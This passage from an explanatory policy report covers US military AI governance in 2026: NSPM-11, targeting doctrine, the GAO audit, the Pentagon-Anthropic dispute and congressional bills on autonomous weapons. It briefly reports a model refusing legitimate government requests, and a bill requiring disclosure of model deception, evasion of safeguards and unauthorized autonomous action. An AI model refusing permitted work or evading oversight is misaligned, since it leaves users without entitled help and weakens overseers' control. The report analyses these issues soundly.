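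Long testing has another drawback in war, because the enemy changes in the meantime. After two years of trials, a classifier may be very good at recognizing camouflage the enemy no longer uses. Early fielding also produces evidence that no test range can, because soldiers see how the system behaves in real weather against a real opponent. The strategy calls for feedback "within days not years" and for updates that arrive faster than the enemy can adapt.

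A hypothetical example shows when the argument works. A force makes 500 attacks a month with software that picks the wrong target 2 per cent of the time. A new version should halve that rate, but six months of testing would delay it, leading to five more wrong attacks a month, or 30 in all. The new version might, however, have a hidden fault that testing would catch. The fault would raise the error rate to 12 per cent, and the force would take three months to notice it in combat and go back to the old software. Fielding a faulty version immediately would therefore cause 150 more wrong attacks than keeping the old one. On average, immediate fielding leads to fewer wrong attacks if the chance of such a fault is below one in six.

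If the force could notice the fault after one month, the number of wrong attacks would fall to 50, and immediate fielding would be better as long as the chance of a fault was below three in eight. The case for speed is therefore strongest when an army closely monitors the systems it fields and can withdraw them quickly, and weakest for mistakes that nobody would notice, such as a munition destroying the wrong vehicle far behind enemy lines.

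It also matters who is harmed when a weapon fails. Hegseth wants his flagship projects to follow an approach in which "failure accelerates learning". That is true of a swarm that crashes on a training range, where the people who bear the loss also benefit from the lesson. If the swarm attacks the wrong village, the harm falls on the villagers instead.

### Trust in the chain of command

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security and ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the memorandum as a move from cautious governance to adopting AI quickly. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service"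 to constitutional rights and privacy law.

Trump asks for more checking in the memorandum than Hegseth did in January, although speed still comes first among its four "pillars" of adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Agencies must rigorously test, evaluate, validate and verify AI, and he gave them 120 days to submit standard methods for doing so. He also wants a plan for a test range for national-security AI.

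The memorandum mentions trust when it ranks the armed forces among the institutions that Americans trust most. It describes this trust as "rooted in an unbroken chain of command and accountability", which runs from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out the mission. This is trust in an institution. A voter cannot inspect a classifier's test results, but she can vote out a president whose officials field a dangerous weapon, if she learns about it. The sergeant who has to launch the munition needs a different kind of trust, because knowing who commands him will not help him judge whether it might mistake a tractor for a tank.

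When Trump turns to the tools themselves, he promises troops "full confidence that those tools will be available when they matter most". He is worried that a supplier or an enemy might disable them. Availability is part of trustworthiness, since a weapon that shuts down in battle is useless, but a weapon that is always available can still attack the wrong things.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum calls accountability a "central pillar". The memorandum's section on accountability makes commanders answerable for meeting obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. It does not address an autonomous weapon that hits the wrong target, although a separate provision requires AI to operate within the law, which presumably includes the law of war. The chain of command also applies to very different kinds of weapon. It includes both an officer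 who approves every shot and one who launched a munition two hours ago and cannot call it back.

### What the new definitions keep and drop

Trump requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines the four qualities:

- **Reliability:** the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
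- **Robustness:** it maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions.
- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- **Controllability:** people can monitor its operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed".

Trump did not repeal the 2020 principles, and Directive 3000.09 still applies them to weapons that use AI. But he ordered the Pentagon to bring its policies into line with the memorandum, so the differences between the memorandum and the principles indicate how the principles may change.

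| Principle of 2020 | Closest provision in NSPM-11 | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable | Accountability stays; "judgment and care" goes |
| Equitable | No "ideological bias" | "Bias" now means political slant |
| Traceable | Training in what AI can and cannot do | The demand for auditable methods and documentation goes |
| Reliable | Reliability, with testing | The quality stays; the demand for explicit, well-defined uses goes |
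| Governable | Controllability | Monitoring and correction stay; deactivation is no longer explicit |
| None | Robustness | New |
| None | Steerability | New |

The change to "bias" matters because unintended bias and ideological bias are different problems. For example, a classifier trained mostly on European roads might mistake another region's pickup trucks for military vehicles. That error has no political motive, so removing ideological bias would not correct it.

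Some of the new vocabulary comes from civilian engineering. The definition of reliability is almost word for word one that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes from an international standard, but it leaves out the standard's time interval. That omission matters because a munition that loiters for hours has more chances to go wrong than one that flies for a minute. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had urged the Pentagon to borrow NIST's terms, including robustness, but advised keeping "responsible" and "traceable" because they were unique to the Pentagon's mission. Neither term is among the four qualities in the memorandum.

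Robustness is a valuable addition because a weapon's worst failures are likely to come in conditions that nobody tested. In 2020 the Pentagon addressed this danger by tying each system to defined uses. The memorandum instead calls for systems that keep working when war takes them outside those uses, as it often will. However, "a level of performance" could mean almost any level, and engineers do not yet know how to guarantee a high one.

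Steerability applies more to general-purpose AI than to a classifier that recognises tanks. Engineers train a large model rather than writing its objectives line by line, so it may end up pursuing something slightly different from what they wanted. Steerability is therefore close to alignment, and five months earlier Hegseth had been willing to accept imperfect alignment. Steerability does not limit whose objectives the system serves, so a perfectly steerable planning agent would carry out an unlawful order as reliably as a lawful one. Trump also directed agencies to prioritise research on all four qualities, which suggests that officials do not consider them solved problems.

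The definition of controllability matters most to the argument about human control. Its phrase "corrective action" could mean calling off an attack in flight or retraining the classifier afterward. Under the second reading, a munition that nobody can recall would count as controllable. Planners who make trust depend on control presumably want the first reading, which the 2020 principle supported slightly better because it included the word "deactivate".

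### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the military approved a revised doctrine on how it chooses targets. The Pentagon has not released the text, but Bloomberg reporters reviewed it. They reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that a new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future shift from the current practice, in which a person initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

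Asked about this, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, because the official described the present and the chapter describes a possible future. Both also use terms they don't define. Targeting involves many steps, and a program that sends a drone to take a second look at a building has initiated an action without hurting anyone. If the program orders a strike while a person only watches, the system amounts to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the human is no longer "in the loop" in the usual sense. Whether the official's promise would prevent that depends on what counts as a critical decision.

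The doctrine seems to focus more on the risk of overtrust than of distrust. It says the military "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human ...", according to Bloomberg. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation cannot replace human thinking. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but Bloomberg reports that it does not provide any.

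Urging caution will probably not achieve much on its own. Holbrook and colleagues told participants that their robot was fallible, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. The doctrine also expects AI to speed up operations, which would give people monitoring the AI less time to disagree with it.

The doctrine is stricter about responsibility than the 2020 principles. It makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tool they use. In military language, effects are the results of an action, so the doctrine comes close to the responsibility for outcomes that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed and the Pentagon left out of the principles.

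### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published *Artificial Intelligence*, its audit of these policies, on 14 October 2026. The audit describes Responsible AI as the Pentagon's way of ensuring that AI is safe and trustworthy, with the goal of adopting it faster. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and one project from each, including work on automatic target recognition and AI agents. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Because GAO selected the ten projects, the results cannot be generalized to the whole department.

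Most of the ten projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the 2021 tenets, but officials in four of them said that the requirements, which state what a system has to do, were not aligned with the tenets. If the Pentagon leaves monitoring out of the requirements, the contractor doesn't have to build it in, testers have no reason to check for it, and adding it later usually costs more. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were still at an early stage, so there may be time to correct this.

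The three officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment may not be the people who will run them. Their uncertainty is still awkward for a department that has chosen to field software quickly, because doing so is much safer if someone is watching for faults.

The 2022 pathway is also unfinished. In April 2026, almost four years after its publication, 29 of its 64 efforts were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The working council meant to coordinate them did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Hegseth's preference for speed cannot fully explain this gap, which began before he took office. Officials blamed other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased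 problems they had during the gap.

The division in charge of Responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, in a department of about three million people. Officials did not expect to hire more while the Pentagon was restructuring the division's parent AI office, which now belongs to the under secretary for research and engineering. Engineers and lawyers on individual projects share the work, but officials on the surveyed projects told the auditors that more access to people who knew the guidelines would help.

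ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the auditors recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and that the Pentagon agreed to both. The Pentagon had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication.

Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. This is often true, because a classifier that mistakes tractors for tanks kills farmers and wastes munitions. But the two can conflict, because a munition that holds fire whenever it detects a person near a tank will destroy fewer tanks. A department that measures speed and usage may not count the lives saved by holding fire.

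### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced a plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would put the military's scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters led by a four-star officer. The team setting it up, Project Agincourt, reports directly to Hegseth.

The command did not yet exist in early December. Vincent obtained a one-page memo, dated 30 November, in which the project's leaders say its mission has official approval. They planned to discuss its powers with Congress by 31 December and to send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. Creating a new unified combatant command requires a law, but the leaders write that if Congress does not pass one, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

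The command's authority over testing and fielding is not yet clear. The mission statement mentions neither testing nor human judgement. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", and the proposals for Congress include powers over purchasing. The closest existing model is probably US Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. With similar powers, the new command could write the requirements for a drone, choose the supplier, arrange trials and train the operators.

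Under the current Directive 3000.09, it would then have much the same duties as a military service, and could not approve a weapon that needed the senior review on its own. The independent test office would also keep the role Congress gave it. An update to the directive could remove the senior review, but only Congress could change the test office's legal duties.

A single headquarters could make monitoring easier. If an Army unit found in March that a classifier failed in snow, the command could warn the Navy and the Marines before they used the same software in April. But a commander whose main task is to field large numbers of drones quickly would be under pressure to call them ready. Congress can decide who else has to agree that the drones are ready, unless Hegseth delegates the authority first.

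## Should the companies that supply the AI be able to limit its use?

In early 2026 the American AI company Anthropic tried to keep two limits on the Pentagon's use of its software, Claude. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Claude is a large language model. Such models mostly read and write text, but with access to other software they can also carry out tasks without step-by-step direction.

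The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about future weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, in an autonomous weapon.

### From contract to blacklist

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Defence and intelligence agencies had already been using Anthropic's Claude for a year. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but had always contained the two limits. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance while those limits were in force.

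That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In his AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the department could not do without Claude, which conflicted with labelling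 its supplier a risk.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal letter, which reached the company on 4 March, was narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on the latest draft of a contract.

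### The company's case

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run them. He added that Anthropic had offered to help improve the weapons' reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted. Better evidence of reliability could in principle remove his objection, so his position is fairly close to that of people who would trust a weapon with a proven record. Anthropic and the Pentagon might have been able to negotiate over a reliability test and a maximum error rate.

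Anthropic defended the surveillance limit for a different reason, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model would not solve that problem and might make it worse.

Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how its models fail, but less about the military's missions. In a January email, Amodei wrote that the company based its limits on its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and was not trying to second-guess the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

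The weapons limit would also have left many uses unrestricted. The Congressional Research Service uses "full autonomy" for weapons with a human out of the loop and treats operator-supervised weapons separately. If the contract followed that usage, Claude could direct a swarm while an officer watched, although Directive 3000.09 classes such a swarm as an autonomous weapon. The limit would not apply if Claude ranked 60 rocket launchers as targets and an officer spent five seconds approving each one.

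### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* that control over operations belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, not to a technology company. This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a supplier that is allowed to forbid one lawful use could later forbid the defence of a particular ally.

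In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential software "reserving control" over its lawful military uses. But the Pentagon had bought Claude with the limits attached and was free to buy something else. Amodei offered more than once to help it move to another supplier.

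"Lawful" is also a weaker restriction than it sounds, because American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that contains the main rules on them. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" is therefore largely trusting the department's present and future leaders. In Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), a former Pentagon official said that existing policy is sufficient. In the same article, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, called the Pentagon's wish for full control "completely reasonable" but thought that the lack of clear, current rules had caused the distrust behind the dispute.

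The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting the limits would have had little effect on its operations in 2026. An official might still be unwilling to give up an option for a war he cannot foresee.

### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

The Pentagon also argued that troops cannot depend on a tool that somebody else can disable. Michael wrote in a memo of 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". A commander would be right to refuse a weapon that its supplier could disable or alter during an operation.

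The evidence in court did not support the claim about Claude, and the government eventually backed away from it. Once Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot access, change or shut down the model. The model does not change by itself either. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

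A model that nobody can switch off may still refuse a task because its makers trained it to. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who were using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one for national-security users. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, but a unit under attack could not wait for a fix. Testing would reveal common refusals but could easily miss rare ones. Unexpected refusals are a form of unreliability, so this argument for excluding Claude is consistent with Amodei's argument for keeping it out of autonomous weapons.

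Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, the arrangement would have been useless to a ship with 22 seconds to stop a missile. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

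### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had excluded Anthropic under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. Both have now ruled, and they reached opposite results:

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that grew out of concerns in 2010 about attacks on military networks | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
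| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Main finding | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The Pentagon reasonably feared that Claude might not do authorised work |
| Result | The designation under this law is unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

Lin noted that after the government dropped its claim about access, its only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was "trust". Officials said they could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models, and they cited its hostility in the press. She thought their behaviour contradicted this. They had kept negotiating after the designation, and the government later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in sensitive work. She ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims, though she dismissed some claims against particular agencies.

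The appeals court split 2–1. The majority held that the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story published by myMotherLode. The judges in the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would build further restrictions into Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she argued that the law does not treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

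The majority applied a lenient standard. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable and that the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour. They relied partly on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. In the California case, nobody disputed that Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation officials complained about. If both courts meant the same episode, they gave it very different weight.

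(The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that an earlier decision by the appeals court had undone a temporary order protecting Anthropic in California. But the appeals court was dealing only with the 2018 law, and the government was still appealing against the California order when Metz, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported the decision for Bloomberg.)

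On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of late November, the court had not announced a decision, and the Pentagon could continue to remove Claude.

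### Who would notice a breach?

Anthropic was cleared of having an off switch, but the same facts make its limits hard to enforce. The company cannot see what military users ask Claude to do. The national-security version of Claude gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the scoring cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". If an officer broke the policy, Anthropic would probably find out from a journalist, a whistleblower or the Pentagon.

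Government auditors or the Pentagon's inspector general, with security clearances, could compare Claude's records with the contract, if the contract defined an autonomous weapon clearly enough for them to recognise one. They could report a breach to Congress without giving the supplier any say in operations, which would meet much of Hegseth's objection. But they would usually review the records after the event, so they might only prevent an unlawful use from being repeated.

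The supplier's remedy is also weak. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after the February deadline. Asked what it would do if the government broke the terms, it said it could end the contract. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* discusses this answer as an "enforcement paradox". Ending a contract does not undo an attack, and a supplier that cannot shut down a model it has already delivered also needs the government's cooperation, or a court's help, to stop the military using it.

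A company could enforce a limit more directly by training its model to refuse prohibited requests. This is the only method that works without the Pentagon's cooperation, and the appeals court's majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear it. But it is a crude form of oversight, because a model asked to assign drones to a list of coordinates may have no way to check whether an officer has approved the list.

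Contract limits still have some value. They give military lawyers a written rule to cite, and an officer who violates it has to do so knowingly or pretend it doesn't apply. A supplier's refusal can also make a disagreement public. This one did, and members of Congress responded with several bills.

### When another supplier says yes

OpenAI said that its agreement rules out three uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. On paper, that is stricter than what Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon accepted those terms within days of blacklisting Anthropic for asking for two of them, so the wording or the power to interpret it was probably different. In a memo to his staff, which a news site published, Amodei called OpenAI's agreed safeguards "safety theater", but he was writing about a rival that had just won the work.

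Google and xAI hold contracts of the same size. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic and other AI companies to accept use for "all lawful purposes", and Hegseth's January order covers any company that sells AI services to the department. He said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that he expected little resistance.

One company's limit therefore restricts the military only if the other suppliers insist on it too, or if the company's model is so much better that the Pentagon will accept conditions. Otherwise the work goes to a supplier that doesn't impose the limit. This could even reduce safety, because if the Pentagon excludes suppliers for admitting what their models cannot do, the others have a reason to keep quiet. That would hurt commanders, who need to hear about a model's weaknesses from the people who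 built it.

Some critics think the public should not have to depend on suppliers for protection. In February, several groups wrote to congressional leaders that Congress should protect Americans' rights, and that Americans should not have to rely on a private company as "the last line of defense" (Axios, *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*, 2026). *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research institute, is more critical of Anthropic. It argues that the company helped persuade people that advanced AI is powerful enough to need controls like those on dangerous weapons, and that the US government then used the same reasoning to claim control for itself.

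### The supplier clauses in NSPM-11

Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on. It also prohibits anyone from materially modifying such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The ban on secret changes is sensible, because an unannounced update would undermine the tests that the old version passed. However, it means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault can warn the military but cannot repair the software until officials agree. The rest of the clause is less clear about usage limits. Taken literally, it concerns what a supplier is able to do, and a contractual promise does not disable software. Based on Lin's findings, Claude would largely comply. But an agency could argue that trained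 refusals "prevent use", or that a company can also prevent use if it can sue over a breach.

The second clause concerns companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Agencies must end their contracts as far as the law allows, even where the company is only a subcontractor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the clause targets companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and notes that many people see it as a response to the Anthropic case. The clause's wording is vaguer, and one refusal during negotiations would not obviously amount to a pattern, but a supplier with a large government business may still avoid refusing because it could lose that business.

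Trump also told agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers. That protects troops if one company fails or withdraws, and it further reduces the influence of any company that wants to set conditions on how its models are used.

An agency can keep a supplier that falls under the second clause if national security requires it, such as for a current operation or testing. The exception lasts at most a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

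## What binding rules have Congress and other states proposed?

A supplier can restrict only its own software, and Directive 3000.09 restricts the Pentagon only until officials rewrite it or waive the senior review. People who don't want to depend on current or future officials want rules that the Pentagon cannot change by itself. Congress can repeal a statute only if both houses vote for the repeal and the president signs it or they override his veto. A treaty could also bind other countries that join it.

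The case for using policy instead of law is that weapons change faster than laws. If Congress had required in 2012 that every armed drone keep a radio link to its operator, commanders facing heavy jamming today would have to follow that rule until both houses agreed to change it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) suggests two ways to reduce this risk. Congress could put the directive into law but let the Pentagon depart from parts of it when necessary, or it could make strict rules expire after a year or two. An expiry date forces Congress to review the rules, but if Congress is deadlocked when the date arrives, the rules lapse even if no one wanted them to.

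### What American law already requires

Congress does most of its work on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law on defence policy that it nearly always passes. Three recent acts contain duties specific to autonomous weapons, which the Congressional Research Service lists:

- **Fiscal 2024, section 251:** the defence secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, and explain the reasons.
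- **Fiscal 2025, section 1066:** the secretary must report every year, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- **Fiscal 2026, section 1061:** the Pentagon must notify the committees of any waiver under the directive.

All three give Congress information but no power to stop a weapon. Still, the committees may know things the public doesn't. If Hegseth had revised the directive by Trump's 3 September deadline, the committees should have heard about it by early October.

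The rule on waivers is the most detailed. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the Pentagon must give written notice of a waiver within 30 days, including its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex. The Pentagon doesn't have to report that a waiver has outlasted its expected length, so a six-month waiver could run for six years unreported. Basumallik and colleagues would require an update whenever a waiver runs past its expected length, and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

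The fiscal 2026 act also requires a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, including whether they comply with the department's ethical principles. Assessments are compulsory for systems with at least 500 users a year and are not due until January 2028. That threshold would cover a targeting program used by thousands of staff officers but might exclude a new munition with 200 trained operators.

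### The Senate committee's clauses

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much more ambitious text for the fiscal 2027 act. It came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight".

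Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, sets out the main provisions:

1. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the design and use of each system must let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
2. Operators must be able to supervise the system and must receive adequate data for monitoring it.
3. The system must include some means of intervention or termination, and a fail-safe that enables manual control.
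4. The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.
5. Its operation must comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.
6. The senior review becomes a legal requirement.
7. The Pentagon's operational test office must ensure that systems work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
8. The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
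9. Nobody may use AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The third provision could change the most. The directive requires only operator-supervised weapons to have a way for operators to stop them after launch. A strict reading of the Senate text would extend this requirement to every weapon the bill covers. A munition like the Harpy, which hunts radars without human supervision, would then be illegal unless someone could stop it after launch. But if a timer that disarms the warhead after two hours counts as a means of termination, little would change. Pentagon lawyers would presumably prefer this looser reading, so senators who want the strict one would be wise to specify it in the bill.

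The phrase "ultimate human responsibility" is harder to define. It comes from Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), parts of which the committee adopted. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (2026) attributes the move to "a public and allied concern" about the country's legal and ethical exposure. But commanders are already responsible for the weapons they use, and if the phrase only repeats that, it assigns blame after a mistake without helping to prevent one. The demand for records is more useful, because investigators could see what the software had detected and why it chose that target.

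The committee's text also bans the use of AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This ban is weak because it depends on the word "appropriate", which the directive leaves undefined. The nuclear ban has no such qualification, but it covers the decision to launch and not the choice of targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have covered both.

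Two other problems could weaken the framework. The text does not directly address the directive's waiver, so Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The test office would also take on a larger job just as the Pentagon was asking Congress to cut the office's budget by two-thirds, according to Liang.

The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would also require large AI contractors to report worrying behaviour by their models, including deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute risk to national security. The Anthropic dispute gave suppliers a reason to keep quiet about their models' weaknesses, so a legal duty to disclose them might help.

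### The House version and the rival bills

The House text leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including the directive, and lists subjects for the new policy to cover, such as a procedure for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating" the use of force. For a munition that nobody can contact after launch, officials would have to name someone who can terminate the attack or acknowledge that no one can. The text would also create a programme for reporting AI incidents.

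A separate House bill addresses automation bias most directly. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in July. For five years, commanders would have to check any AI-generated target against a source that doesn't use AI. An independent source might have stopped the Patriot crew from shooting down the British Tornado in 2003, but the bill would not have applied to that crew because it exempts missile defence.

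The bill's general rule is looser than its title suggests. It would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentional lethal uses. Any one of the three would be enough, so a weapon that fires unless its supervisor objects could comply without anyone approving the shot.

Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would instead widen the definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive defines it as one that can select *and* engage targets without further human intervention, while the bill includes any weapon that can "identify, select, or engage targets" without that intervention. A drone that spots tanks by itself but waits for permission to attack would become an autonomous weapon, and so, it seems, would a missile that homes in on a radar chosen by the pilot. The wider definition would cover systems whose operators approve targets in a few seconds, which the directive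 treats as semi-autonomous. But it would also cover a large share of existing guided weapons, and rules strict enough for a munition that selects and attacks targets on its own might be excessive for those.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these clauses appears to have become law by early December. The House passed its defence bill 219–206 on 22 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The Senate committee had approved its own version 18–9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*, but a vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed 50–46 on 14 July. Democratic senators had written most of the autonomous-weapons text, but their party opposed beginning debate for unrelated reasons. Its Senate leader cited Trump's military actions involving Iran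 and the size of the budget.

In November the Democrats won both houses of the next Congress. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (17 November 2026) reports that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and that the bill's future was uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and military spending together, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports that current funding expires on 11 December.

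If Congress does not pass a bill before its term ends in early January, the current versions will lapse. Democrats could then write a stricter bill, but it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.

### The Red Cross proposal

Autonomous weapons already fall under the law of war, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions in attack. States have not agreed whether to add rules specifically for these weapons. The best-known proposal, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), would ban two types of autonomous weapons and restrict the rest.

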